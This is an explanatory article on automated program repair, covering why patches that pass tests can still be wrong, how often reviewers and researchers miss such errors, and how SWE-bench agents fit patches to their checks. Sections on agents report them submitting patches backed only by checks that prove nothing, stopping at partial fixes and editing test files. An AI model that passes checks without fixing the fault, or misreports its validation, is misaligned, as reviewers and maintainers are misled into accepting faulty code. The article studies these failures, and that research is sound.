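# Errors in automated program repairs that human reviewers miss

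## How a wrong repair passes its tests and reaches a reviewer

Automated program repair tools change the source code of a program with a known fault until the fault is gone or appears to be. The early tools, from around 2009, tried small edits more or less blindly. AI agents, which are language models that can read a code base, edit files and run commands, now do most of this work. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) describes agents that submit pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) to other people's repositories.

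Nearly all of these tools check their patches by running tests. A test pairs an input with the output the program should produce. A project may have thousands of tests, but they still cover only some of what the program does. A patch can therefore pass every test and still be wrong, so a person normally reads it before it goes into the project.

### One fault and two tests

Suppose an online shop takes 10% off every order of at least 100. The code reads:

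```
def discounted(total):
    if total > 1000:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

The threshold is wrong, so an order of 200 gets no discount. The checkout page calls this function, and so does a page staff use to quote prices for phone orders. The project's two tests both go through the checkout. The first checks that an order of 200 costs 180, and the second checks that an order of 2000 costs 1800. Currently the first fails and the second passes. The right repair is to change the condition to `total >= 100`.

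### From the failing test to a patch

*Program Repair* (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022) defines the task as finding a change, preferably a small one, that makes a faulty program pass the tests it currently fails while still passing the others. The failing tests stand for the fault, and the passing tests stand for all the behavior the repair should preserve.

An older tool first ranks the places where the fault might be, usually by comparing the lines that run in failing tests with those that run in passing ones. In the shop example, both tests run the `if` line, but only the failing test reaches `return total`. The tool therefore ranks `return total` first, although the mistake is two lines above it.

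Next the tool generates candidate edits and tries them. GenProg, the best known of the early tools, can delete a statement, insert a copy of a statement from elsewhere in the program, or replace one statement with such a copy. It reuses existing statements on the assumption that the right code is probably already somewhere in the program. GenProg keeps a population of altered programs, carries over the ones that pass more tests, recombines them, and stops when one passes every test or time runs out. In the shop example, it can replace the suspicious `return total` with a copy of the nearby `return total * 0.9`. Both tests then pass, but every order gets the discount, including an order of 5.

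That search could not have found the correct repair. The repair needs the number 100, which occurs nowhere in the function, and `>=` where the code has `>`. The review article *Automated Program Repair* makes the same point with a function that classifies triangles. The missing comparison, `a == c`, appears nowhere in the program, so a tool that only copies existing code cannot add it. A tool that can edit inside a condition does better but may still produce a wrong repair. Changing 1000 to 100 gives `total > 100`, which passes both tests but should use `>=`.

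Other tools reason their way to the edit. SemFix replaces the suspicious condition with an unknown function *f* and works out from the tests what *f* has to return. For the shop it would get

*f*(200) = true and *f*(2000) = true,

since the code takes 10% off only when the condition holds. It then builds an expression that satisfies both equations. `total >= 100` does, and so do `total > 100` and the bare constant `true`. Neither test requires *f* to be false for any order at all, so the tool has no grounds for preferring a discount with a lower limit to a discount for everybody. The reasoning is exact, but the requirement that small orders pay full price isn't in the data.

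### How an agent checks its own work

An agent usually starts from a bug report in ordinary language. Shi, Yang and Chen (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, trace the change from tools that locate, repair and validate in a fixed order to agents that choose at each point whether to search, edit or run something. They also gave agents the output of six recent methods for locating faults. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the agents solved slightly fewer problems with this guidance than without it, so agents evidently find relevant code without much help. But an agent that reaches relevant code has not necessarily found the cause. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, describe a security repair by Google DeepMind's agent in which the crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory, but the fault was in how the program tracked nested XML elements.

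A bug report can contain information that the tests leave out. If the reporter writes "the discount should start at 100", the agent has all or most of the rule. If the reporter writes "I spent 200 and got no discount", the agent has about as much information as GenProg did, plus whatever it can gather from documentation and the surrounding code.

Often there is also no test for the fault yet, because developers tend to write one along with the fix. SWE-bench, the standard benchmark for such agents, reproduces this situation. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a patch counts as successful if one group of tests goes from failing to passing and a second group keeps passing. The shop's 200 test would belong to the first group and its 2000 test to the second. The agent can't see the tests for the reported fault, so it has to devise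 any check for that fault on its own.

Agents differ greatly in how often they write new tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compares six models from late 2025 on the same 500 problems. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while MiniMax M2 wrote them for 98.6% and solved 61.0%. The test files contained more statements that print a value for the model to read than assertions that can fail.

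A passing check may also have nothing to do with the fault. If an agent edits the discount function and then runs the 2000 test, a pass gives it no evidence about the complaint, because that test passed before the edit too. To measure how common this is, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded the checks an agent ran after its first edit in 643 runs on 110 problems. They then reran each check on the original faulty code and on the developers' own fix. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the faulty code. In 23.8% of the runs where the researchers did not intervene, the agent submitted a patch whose only passing checks were of this kind.

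Xu and Wu then tried sending the agent the result of each re-run on the faulty code. With this feedback, 13.6% of submissions rested on uninformative checks, compared with 21.4% when the agent got only a general reminder to think about its evidence. The share of problems solved was nearly the same (66.8% against 66.0%), so in this experiment better checking did not noticeably increase the number of correct patches.

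Even a check that catches the fault can mislead. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) notes that an agent may stop at a partial patch once its own reproduction of the bug passes. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test written by the same model can rest on the same misreading of the report as the patch. For example, an agent that takes "from 100" to mean "above 100" will write `total > 100`, and may well add a test asserting that an order of exactly 100 pays full price, which the patch will pass. Wu and colleagues therefore do not count a test as unseen evidence if the agent used its result while revising. The agent cannot have used independent tests in this way, because they are written or generated after the repair and the tool never has access to them.

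### Plausible, correct and overfitting patches

A *plausible patch* passes all the tests available to the repair tool, whether or not it is correct. A *correct patch* removes the fault and preserves all other intended behaviour. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, describe it as a patch that "fixes and only fixes the bug". An *overfitting patch* is plausible but fails on inputs the available tests do not cover.

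To tell correct patches from overfitting ones, researchers usually check whether a patch behaves like the *reference patch*, the fix that the project's developers accepted. The code itself can differ. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed in their text from the developers' version, and some of those changed a different part of the program.

Here are four patches for the shop. All of them pass both tests, and all of them are wrong.

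| Patch | What it changes | Exposing input | Price charged | Right price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special case | Adds `if total == 200: return 180` | Order of 300 | 300 | 270 |
| Removed condition | Returns `total * 0.9` for every order | Order of 50 | 45 | 50 |
| Shifted boundary | Changes the condition to `total > 100` | Order of exactly 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Checkout correction | Leaves the function alone; the checkout itself takes 10% off totals from 100 to 1000 | Phone order of 200 | 200 | 180 |

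The special case overfits in the crudest way, by copying the test's answer into the program. *Automated Program Repair* treats this as the extreme case and says that the older tools more commonly overfitted by disabling or deleting functionality that the tests barely covered. Removing the condition is an example of this more common kind, a *code-removal patch*, which passes the tests by deleting or bypassing code. The checkout correction is a *symptom fix*, which stops the visible failure without correcting its cause.

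Adding checkout tests at 300, 50 and 100 would eliminate the special case, the removed condition and the shifted boundary. Checkout tests would not eliminate the checkout correction, however many were added, because every price the checkout charges is now right. Somebody would have to test the function directly or think to test phone orders. A bigger test suite also doesn't make a tool better at finding the right repair. In *An Empirical Study on the Suitability of Test-based Patch Acceptance Criteria*, Zemín, Godio and colleagues (2025) gave four older tools suites of about 100 and about 1,000 tests for small programs. Overfitting went down, but few new correct repairs appeared, and some tools produced fewer correct repairs than before.

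The shop's tests check the exact price, so they are weak only in their inputs. Real tests can also be weak in what they check. Xiong and colleagues give an example of each weakness from open-source Java projects. In a charting library, drawing a chart with no data caused a crash. The repair tool jKali inserted `if (true) return;` at the top of the drawing method, so the method never draws anything. The test that had failed now passed, and a related test still passed, because both checked only that no error occurred and not whether a chart was drawn.

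Their other example is a text-replacement function that crashed when an entry in one of its lists was missing. The developers' fix skips the missing entries. The tool Nopol instead wrapped the whole loop in `if (repeat)`, where `repeat` is an unrelated setting of the function. By coincidence, that setting was on in every test that had passed before and off in every test that had failed. The failing tests also didn't need the loop, so every test gave the right output with Nopol's patch.

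### What the reviewer reads

The patch reaches a person as a diff, a listing of the lines removed and added with a little unchanged code around them, usually next to a note that the tests pass. For the shifted boundary the diff is:

```
-    if total > 1000:
+    if total > 100:
```

The correct patch differs from this one by a single equals sign, and either version resolves the complaint about the 200 order. To reject the wrong one, a reviewer has to know that the rule is "at least 100" and check what happens at exactly 100. The checkout correction is hard to catch for a different reason, which is that the evidence against it is in the phone-order page, and the diff does not include that file. Removing the condition makes the function shorter and neater. Of the four patches, only the special case looks odd, and it might not in a real program with less obvious numbers.

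Agents' diffs also tend to include changes the repair doesn't need. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reports 2,717 unneeded changes across 6,724 agent patches. Automatic pruning guided by the agents' own tests could not remove 617 of these changes because the tests depended on them. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that agents changed at least one test file in 37% of 1,259 fixes for performance problems, though the share may differ for other kinds of fixes. The reviewer of such a patch has to judge the tests along with the code, and a test written by an agent can enforce the agent's own misreading of the problem.

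According to Wheeler's guide for developers, *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the security company 1Password says that being confident a security patch is fully correct often takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one. 1Password was writing only about complex vulnerabilities, and Wheeler also reports criticism of how the company ran its tests of AI patches. The point about understanding still seems sound, because someone who understands the discount rule and everything that calls the function could have written `>= 100` unaided.

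### Misses, false alarms and the share of wrong patches

Accepting a wrong patch is a *miss*, and rejecting a correct one is a *false alarm*. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong patches that reviewers accept. It has to be read together with false alarms, because a reviewer could avoid every miss by rejecting all patches, including the correct ones.

Neither rate says how many of the accepted patches are wrong. That depends also on what arrives for review. Take 100 plausible patches of which 20 are wrong, and a reviewer with a miss rate of 30% who raises false alarms on 10% of the correct patches (figures chosen for the arithmetic). The reviewer accepts 6 of the 20 wrong patches and 72 of the 80 correct ones. That makes 78 accepted patches, 6 of them wrong, or 7.7%. In general, with *w* for the share of wrong patches, *m* for the miss rate and *a* for the false-alarm rate,

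share of accepted patches that are wrong = *wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*)).

The same reviewer does very differently with other supplies:

| Wrong patches among 100 | Wrong patches accepted | All patches accepted | Wrong share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 84 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 6 | 78 | 7.7% |
| 50 | 15 | 60 | 25% |
| 80 | 24 | 42 | 57% |

A supply of patches can be worse than the one in the table's last row. In *Attention*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran a tool that lists every plausible patch it can construct, whereas most tools stop at the first. They judged only 83 of its 1,988 plausible patches correct. The reviewer in the table would accept about 75 of the correct patches and about 570 of the wrong ones. Nobody would run a project this way, but the extreme case shows why a miss rate from one experiment doesn't carry over directly to another setting. The calculation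 also holds the reviewer's two rates constant, but a person who has just rejected thirty patches in a row may read the next one differently.

Poor patches do harm even when the reviewer catches them. Xiong and colleagues cite an experiment by Tao and others in which developers given low-quality patches did worse at debugging than developers given none.

### Who does the reviewing

The evidence on missed errors comes from four groups of people, who bring different knowledge to the same diff. Students can read the code but may have little practice in reviewing, and they seldom know the project. Professional developers have that practice, but in experiments they usually review programs they don't know, and would have to infer a rule like "at least 100" from whatever the experimenters give them. Wu and colleagues raise this concern about one study, noting that none of the 35 professionals who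 judged its patches maintained the projects, so their agreement is an outside opinion on an unwritten specification.

*Maintainers* are the people responsible for a project. They are the most likely to know about the phone-order page, and they make the final decision on a patch. Others may filter patches before maintainers see them. Popa and Flynn write that automatic checks discard weaker CodeMender patches, and human researchers then review every remaining patch before it goes to a project. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme for securing open-source software, outside security engineers check each finding and help to develop the patches, and maintainers decide which patches to deploy.

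Researchers who label patches sort them into correct and overfitting for use in later studies. They generally have the reference patch to compare against, which no maintainer facing a new bug has. Studies often treat these labels as ground truth when counting the errors that others miss, but some of the labels are wrong.

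## What researchers and professional developers get wrong when they label patches

When researchers publish a new repair tool, they report how many of its patches are correct. They usually judge this themselves by comparing each plausible patch with the reference patch. Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, see three problems with this. The researchers may not know the repaired program well enough to judge, they have an interest in finding their own patches correct, and there can be far too many patches to read. One experiment cited in the paper produced more than 66,000.

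In 2019, Le, Bao and colleagues, in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, had professional developers judge a sample of such patches again.

### 35 developers, 189 patches

The sample contained 189 patches from eight tools, for bugs in 13 real Java projects. One of the tools, Nopol, produced half of them (95). Three groups of researchers had already labelled the patches, and some members of one group also worked on this study.

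Of the 35 developers, 33 worked for two large software companies and two for an educational institution. They averaged 3.5 years of experience. The companies count anyone with less than three years as junior, so 20 were junior and 15 were senior.

For each patch, a web page showed the tool's patch with the reference patch and linked to the full source files and the failing test. The developers answered yes, no or "I don't know" when asked whether the tool's patch was "semantically equivalent to the correct patch", meaning that it does the same thing. Five developers judged each patch. Each developer had about an hour to judge 27 patches, or a little over two minutes per patch.

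All five gave the same verdict on 118 patches, calling 95 incorrect and 23 correct. A majority agreed on 187, calling 152 incorrect and 35 correct.

Le and colleagues give no miss rate for a single developer, but their counts let us calculate a range. Leaving out the "I don't know" answers, the developers were unanimous on 132 of the 152 patches that the majority rejected. On each of the other 20, one or two of the five developers said "correct". That makes 20 to 40 misses in 760 judgements (5 × 152), or 3% to 5%. By the same reasoning, developers raised 12 to 24 false alarms in 175 judgements of the 35 patches that the majority accepted, or 7% to 14%. These rates take the majority's verdict as the truth, so a mistake that three of the five developers made counts as the right answer.

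Each group of five had roughly the same mix of juniors and seniors, but neither the published paper nor the preprint by Le and colleagues (2018) compares juniors with seniors. The published results therefore don't show whether the seniors missed fewer errors.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is a poor guide here, because four patches in five were wrong. Two people who each rejected 80% of the patches at random would still agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of patches on which two judges agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each uses each label, then

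κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of developers averaged 0.691. That is "substantial" agreement on one common scale (0.61 to 0.80) but only "fair" on another that Le and colleagues cite (0.67 to 0.80). Well-regarded collections of human labels in other fields often score no higher, though.

The same measure can compare the tool authors with the majority of the developers. These are the counts for the 187 patches that had a majority verdict:

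| Majority of developers | Authors: incorrect | Authors: correct | Authors: undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 133 | 10 | 9 | 152 |
| Correct | 2 | 33 | 0 | 35 |
| Total | 135 | 43 | 9 | 187 |

The two sides agree on 133 + 33 = 166 patches, so *p*ₒ is 0.888. By chance they would both say "incorrect" on (152/187) × (135/187) = 58.7% of the patches and both say "correct" on (35/187) × (43/187) = 4.3%, so *p*ₑ is 0.630. Kappa is then 0.258/0.370 = 0.697, about the same as the developers' agreement with one another.

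Kappa measures only agreement. Five people who all overlook the same error agree perfectly.

### The authors' mistakes

Taking the majority as the standard, the authors accepted 10 of the 152 wrong patches, a miss rate of 6.6%, and left another 9 undecided. They rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. Although these error rates are low, the 10 wrong patches made up 23% of the 43 patches the authors accepted, because 81% of all the patches were wrong. The 23% matters to someone reading a paper about a repair tool, because researchers advertise the number of correct patches their tools produce.

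All five developers disagreed with the authors on 6 of the 10 patches, so a couple of careless developers can't explain those cases. One of the 10 is a Nopol patch that checks the wrong condition when stopping a timer. The developers reached no majority on two patches, which the authors had also called correct.

Authors might favour their own tools when they label patches. Le and colleagues don't separate the labels that authors gave to their own patches from those they gave to competitors' patches, so their counts can't distinguish favouritism from ordinary error.

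The developers spent longer on disputed patches, where the authors and the majority differed. The effect is small (a Cliff's delta of 0.278). In a random pair of one disputed and one undisputed patch, the disputed one is about 28 percentage points more likely to have taken longer than to have taken less time.

### Slips and real disagreements

Some of the developers' disagreements were simple mistakes. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority on a patch to look at it again, without telling them they were in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them switched to the majority's answer.

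The other three kept theirs. One was unsure about a complex expression, one pointed to a small difference that others might ignore, and the third thought the two patches had similar purposes. The third case involved a function that puts a backslash before certain characters and was wrongly doing so for forward slashes in Java text. The reference patch adds a new setting for forward slashes, while the tool's patch reuses the existing setting for single quotes. If every caller wants both settings on or both off, the patches do the same thing. Whether they are equivalent then depends on whether somebody might later want one without the other, and more careful reading wouldn't settle that.

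Eight replies is a small sample, and being asked to look again is a hint that something may be wrong. Nobody asked the developers in the majority to reconsider, and some of them might have changed their answers too. Still, if most errors are slips, having several people judge each patch is a good remedy. If five reviewers each have an independent 10% chance of a slip, the chance that three or more slip on the same patch is under 1%. The remedy fails when reviewers tend to miss the same problems, because their errors are no longer independent.

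### Judging with the answer in view

Everyone in this study, including the tool authors, could see the reference patch. A reviewer normally has to work out what the program should do and then check whether the patch makes it do that. The reference patch showed participants most of what the program should do, so they could check the tool's patch by comparing two short diffs. In the shop example, anyone who sees `total >= 100` next to `total > 100` will notice the missing equals sign. The checkout correction would also look suspicious, because the reference patch edits the discount function and the tool's patch edits a different file.

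The mix of patches probably helped too, because a reviewer in a project where most proposed changes are fine may be more trusting than these developers were.

Some conditions made the task harder than ordinary review. The developers didn't know the projects, and two minutes is a short time to judge a patch, so a maintainer might catch errors that they missed. On balance, though, the miss rates of 3% to 5% for individual developers and 6.6% for tool authors are probably lower bounds for review without a reference patch. The false alarm rates are not, because a question about equivalence encourages people to reject a patch for any difference from the reference, even a harmless one.

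### Errors that reading did not find

Ye and colleagues checked researchers' labels by running the patched programs. They collected 638 patches from 14 tools, all for bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of real Java bugs. The researchers who built the tools had labelled 257 of these patches correct. Ye and colleagues then used two test generators to produce about 4.5 million tests from the programs with the reference patch applied. EvoSuite evolves its tests to reach as many branches of the code as possible, while Randoop strings together random method calls. Each test records what the reference program does with some input, so a patch that fails the test behaves differently from the reference.

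Of the 257 patches, 160 had the same code as the reference patch and passed every test. Of the remaining 97, 16 failed at least one test. Ye and colleagues examined these 16 by hand, concluded that 10 were overfitting patches, and sent the evidence to the researchers who had labelled them correct. The researchers agreed about all 10. Five of them said they had missed the relevant inputs or given them too little thought.

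About one in ten of the patches that needed judgement had the wrong label. The 10 mislabelled patches came from 6 of the 14 tools, so the errors are hard to attribute to one careless team.

Four of the 10 patches returned a wrong value. Three, including one of those four, raised no error on inputs for which the reference program does. Two raised an error where the reference doesn't, and two ran out of memory. So seven of the ten differed from the reference at least partly in when the program fails. Researchers comparing two patches may think mainly about what the program returns on sensible inputs, although the pattern could also reflect what test generators are good at finding. As for how the errors arose, four of the ten patches came from Nopol and ACS, tools that specialise in repairing conditions.

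The two patches that ran out of memory came from a tool called CapGen, which had found the right statement and put it in the wrong place. The code reads through a text pattern, and `next(pos)` moves the reading position forward. Here are the reference patch and one of CapGen's patches, shown together:

```
  char[] c = pattern.toCharArray();
+ next(pos);                               <- CapGen
  if (escapingOn && c[start] == QUOTE) {
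+     next(pos);                           <- reference
```

In the reference patch, the position moves only when the program meets a quotation mark with escaping turned on, whereas in CapGen's patch it always moves. The other wrong patch inserts the statement one line earlier than CapGen's does. CapGen also produced a third patch, identical to the reference, so whoever labelled these had the same statement in three neighbouring places and accepted all three. Ye and colleagues remark that a reader is unlikely to spot a memory error from the code alone, which is fair, but a reader could have spotted that the statement had moved outside the `if`.

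The generated tests missed some errors too. Ye and colleagues read the 81 patches that had passed and found two more wrong ones, both for a function that adds complex numbers. The reference patch first checks that the second number exists, raising a specific error if it doesn't, and then checks whether either number is undefined. The tools' patches make the same checks in the opposite order. If the second number is missing, the program crashes with a generic error, unless the first number is undefined, in which case it returns an undefined result and raises no error.

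Wang, Wen and colleagues (2019) present one of these two patches, CapGen's, as correct in *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* and say that the order of the checks makes no difference. The patch had also passed their student review, in which 27 third-year undergraduates rechecked 174 patches that tool authors had called correct. Three students checked each patch with the reference patch in view. They rejected only six, but about three quarters of the patches were identical to the reference, so the students had only about 50 real decisions to make. The final set of 177 "correct" patches still includes the CapGen patch and a Nopol patch, one of the ten that Ye and colleagues had exposed.

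### How far generated tests can check people

Generated tests caught errors that people missed, but they failed to expose most of the incorrect patches when Le and colleagues used them for labelling. The tests came from Randoop and DiffTGen. DiffTGen uses EvoSuite to search for inputs that reach the changed code, then compares the outputs of the two patched programs. Le and colleagues report that the tests exposed fewer than a fifth of the incorrect patches. By their own counts, that is about right for each tool alone (27 of 152 for DiffTGen and 31 for Randoop), but together the two exposed 51, or a third.

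Later studies got better results. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Patch Correctness Assessment*, tested the same generators and several other methods on 902 patches from 21 tools. They first rechecked the labels, much as Ye and colleagues had done, and found 12 patches that researchers had wrongly labelled correct. Some of the 12 may be ones that Ye and colleagues also found, because the two collections overlap.

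| Study | Wrong patches | DiffTGen | Randoop | EvoSuite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | 152 | 18% | 20% | not used |
| Ye and colleagues | 381 | 38% | 31% | 65% |
| Wang and colleagues (2020) | 654 | 31% | 34% | 54% |

EvoSuite accounts for most of the improvement. DiffTGen gets its inputs from EvoSuite but compares only output values, so it can't detect a patch that crashes before returning anything. EvoSuite's own tests also check for errors. In the study by Ye and colleagues, EvoSuite and Randoop together exposed 72% of the wrong patches.

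Even so, people who can see the reference patch are much better at rejecting wrong patches than any of these generators alone. The tests are useful because they find errors that people miss. In the study by Le and colleagues, the tests exposed one patch that the authors had called correct and three they had left undecided. The developers spent no longer on the patches the tests exposed than on the rest, so a quick human review does not necessarily mean that the tests can be skipped.

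In the 2020 study by Wang and colleagues, nine methods together flagged 93% of the wrong patches. Several also flagged dozens of correct patches, so a project couldn't reject every patch that any method flagged. The study's best combination, a majority vote of EvoSuite, Randoop and a trained classifier, caught 66.5% of the wrong patches and flagged 4 of the 248 correct ones.

All these figures depend on having a reference patch, and the methods that work without one are weaker. Looking only for new crashes caught 10% to 14% of the wrong patches, with no false alarms. A method by Xiong and colleagues, which compares how the program runs before and after the repair, caught 39% but also flagged 51 correct patches. More recent methods judge a patch by how natural its code looks. In *A Large-scale Empirical Review of Patch Correctness Checking Approaches*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) found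 that these substantially outperform the older methods that examine code without running it.

Nearly all the patches in these studies come from tools that predate language models. The 2020 collection includes one tool based on a neural network, SequenceR. Tests generated by EvoSuite caught only 34% of its wrong patches, and those generated by Randoop caught under 4%. These results are weak evidence about today's agents because they come from one tool, but they give no reason to expect that generated tests will catch more of the agents' errors.

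### When the reference patch is the problem

A patch can fail a test generated from the reference program and still be correct. Ye and colleagues found that 16 patches researchers had labelled correct failed such a test, but 6 of them were correct after all. This contradicts Le and colleagues, who consider it beyond doubt that a patch is wrong if it fails such a test.

In two of these cases the reference patch was at fault. One of the two tool patches raises an error on an illegal value, which the reference patch silently ignores. Ye and colleagues think the tool's patch may be better. In a third case, the project's developers had included an optimisation, a table of precalculated logarithms, in the same change as the fix. The tool's patch failed because it computed the logarithm as 15.104412573075518, while the table has 15.104412573075516.

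The other three false alarms came from the way the tests compare programs. One test set the accuracy of a calculation to about −1397, a meaningless value that a human tester would not have tried. Two patches raised the right error, but from a different function. In the 2020 study, Randoop generated tests that recorded the reference program's version label, and six correct patches failed because their label was different.

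People have to decide which differences from the reference matter, and they don't all decide the same way. Ye and colleagues excused a patch that raised the same error from another function and faulted one that raised a different error for a missing number. Both decisions are defensible, but a stricter or looser reader would have counted a different number of mislabelled patches.

One patch shows how long such a question can stay open. The bug is in a charting library, where a copied data series keeps the old series' minimum and maximum. The reference patch resets the two values when the program makes the copy. Three tools, Arja, DeepRepair and jGenProg, instead recalculate them whenever the program adds an item to a series. The Arja paper called this patch correct, the DeepRepair paper called it overfitting, and the jGenProg paper left it undecided. Most of the developers recruited by Le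 and colleagues judged it incorrect, and DiffTGen found an input on which its output differed from the reference patch's. Ye and colleagues then discussed the patch by email with the DeepRepair and jGenProg authors, who came to see it as correct. If they are right, most of the developers raised a false alarm on this patch, which is one of the nine that authors had left undecided and most developers called incorrect.

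## Patches fitted to the tests instead of the requirement

The two tests in the shop example allow many wrong repairs. Suppose the form of the condition is fixed as `total >= t` and the repair tool only has to choose a whole number for *t*. The tests at 200 and 2000 allow every *t* from 0 to 200, so 201 thresholds pass, but only one is right. Adding a test that an order of 50 costs 50 still leaves 150. Ruling out all the wrong thresholds requires tests at both 99 and 100.

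Real tools choose among far more than 201 edits. Wu and colleagues describe an analysis by Long and Rinard of two older tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong plausible patches outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Allowing more kinds of edit could lead to fewer correct repairs, because the tools took longer to check all the candidates and there were more wrong patches at which they might stop.

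### Incomplete fixes and new faults

*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) separates the inputs a faulty program gets wrong from those it gets right. An overfitting patch can fail to fix some of the first group (*incomplete fixing*), break some of the second (*regression introduction*), or do both. The shop's faulty code is wrong for orders from 100 to 1000. The special case for 200 fixes only one of those orders and breaks nothing else, so it is an incomplete fix. Removing the condition fixes all of them but introduces a regression, because it breaks every order under 100.

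The inputs tested determine which of these happens, as a toy function from the same paper shows. The function should return *x* + 1 for whole numbers from 1 to 7 and *x* − 1 for all others. The faulty version returns *x* + 1 only for 1 to 4, so it is wrong for 5, 6 and 7. The repair tool can only compare *x* with constants.

| Inputs tested | Condition the tool may build | Still wrong | Newly wrong |
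|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 7, 8 | `x > 0 and x < 8` | none | none |
| 0, 1, 6, 8 | `x > 0 and x < 7` | 7 | none |
| 0, 1, 7, 10 | `x > 0 and x < 10` | none | 8, 9 |
| −1, 1, 6, 8 | `x > -1 and x < 7` | 7 | 0 |

Every row has four tests. The first row does better only because its inputs lie on either side of the two places where the behaviour should change.

Generating extra tests helps much more against new faults than against incomplete fixes, because a generator that has only the faulty program can only record what that program does. The toy program gives the correct output for an input of 8, so the generated test is also correct, and it rules out `x < 10`. For an input of 5, the program wrongly returns 4, so the generated test expects 4 and a correct fix would fail it.

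Yu, Martinez and colleagues tried to filter out such tests. Their method gives the generated tests to Nopol one at a time and drops any for which Nopol can't find a patch. It usually drops the test at 5, because no single range can include 1 and 7 but exclude 5. But if the developers' tests stop at 6, a generated test that asserts the faulty answer at 7 doesn't conflict with them, so the method keeps it. On 224 real Java bugs, the method could have reduced regressions for 19 and did so for 16. For incomplete fixes, Wu and colleagues count two bugs where it helped and two where it did harm.

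A project's existing tests have the same limitation, because they mostly check behavior that already worked. A reviewer often has to go back to the requirement to notice that a patch leaves part of the fault unrepaired.

### The first measurement

Most early evaluations judged a tool's patches with the same tests the tool had used to build them. In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues published *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, which they believe was the first systematic evaluation with independent tests. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted in an introductory course. Each program had one test suite that the instructor had written from the assignment and another that the researchers had created, mostly with a test generator called KLEE, to cover every branch of a model solution. GenProg and a similar tool, TrpAutoRepair, generated patches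 using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the patched programs on their own tests.

The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the independent tests. When a program already passed most of its tests before repair, the tools were as likely to break independent tests as to fix them. Trimming patches to their smallest working form made no difference, so a short diff is not evidence that a patch generalises.

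The students also overfitted. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their program failed but not what the tests were, and their final versions often failed tests in the second suite. The researchers found no significant difference between the students' versions and the tools' patches. The students were beginners and the programs were tiny, but the result suggests that anyone who edits a program until the tests pass risks overfitting.

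One of the assignments was to return the median of three numbers, `n1`, `n2` and `n3`. A student's program returned nothing when `n3` was the median and `n1` was larger than `n2`. Working this time from the six KLEE tests, GenProg dropped one of the conditions for returning `n1` and added:

```
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

Only one of the six tests has `n2` below `n1`. Its inputs are 2, 0 and 1, and their median happens to be the third number, so the patched program passes all six tests. But it returns 8 for 6, 2 and 8, instead of 6. The student's version failed one of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version fails two. A reviewer could reject this patch without seeing any tests, because the new rule returns `n3` without comparing it with anything.

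### What agents fit their patches to

An agent on SWE-bench doesn't have the tests used to evaluate its patch, so it can only fit the patch to the example in the issue (the bug report or request it starts from) and to whatever checks it has. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 problems in which those checks were generated tests. Among patches that passed the generated tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the benchmark's hidden evaluation.

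The models could then revise their patches using the test results. After revision, 22 more patches from each model passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the hidden evaluation rose by only 8 for Claude and 9 for GPT-4o. The number that passed the generated tests but failed the hidden evaluation therefore rose by more, 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and the effects may differ in size for current ones.

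The hidden tests also have gaps. Developers wrote them to check one particular fix and had no reason to anticipate the other ways a patch could be wrong. Even SWE-bench Verified has these gaps, although people screened its 500 problems from Python projects for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

### Strengthening the tests

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to look for these gaps in two stages. In the first, the model writes new tests from the issue, the reference patch and the existing tests. It rewrites any test that requires a detail of the reference patch, such as the wording of an error message. An analysis of the code then finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and the model adds tests for any of these lines that no test has run.

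In the second stage, the model writes wrong patches on purpose by making subtle changes to the reference patch, and keeps the versions that still pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is equivalent to the reference. If a version that isn't equivalent also passes the new tests, the model writes a test to catch it. If an equivalent version fails, the model loosens the test it failed.

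The researchers took 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, all of which had passed the original tests, and ran the strengthened tests on them. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

The failures came from 251 of the 500 problems, and an average of nearly nine agents failed on each of those 251. In one problem from Django, a web framework, 25 patches had the same flaw. Agreement among several agents is therefore poor evidence that a patch is right.

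Adding tests for lines that no test had run raised the number of problems with at least one failing patch only from 190 to 198. Adding tests designed to catch deliberately wrong patches then raised it to 251. Knowing that the tests run every changed line therefore gives a reviewer little assurance that a patch is correct.

### What kinds of errors the audits found

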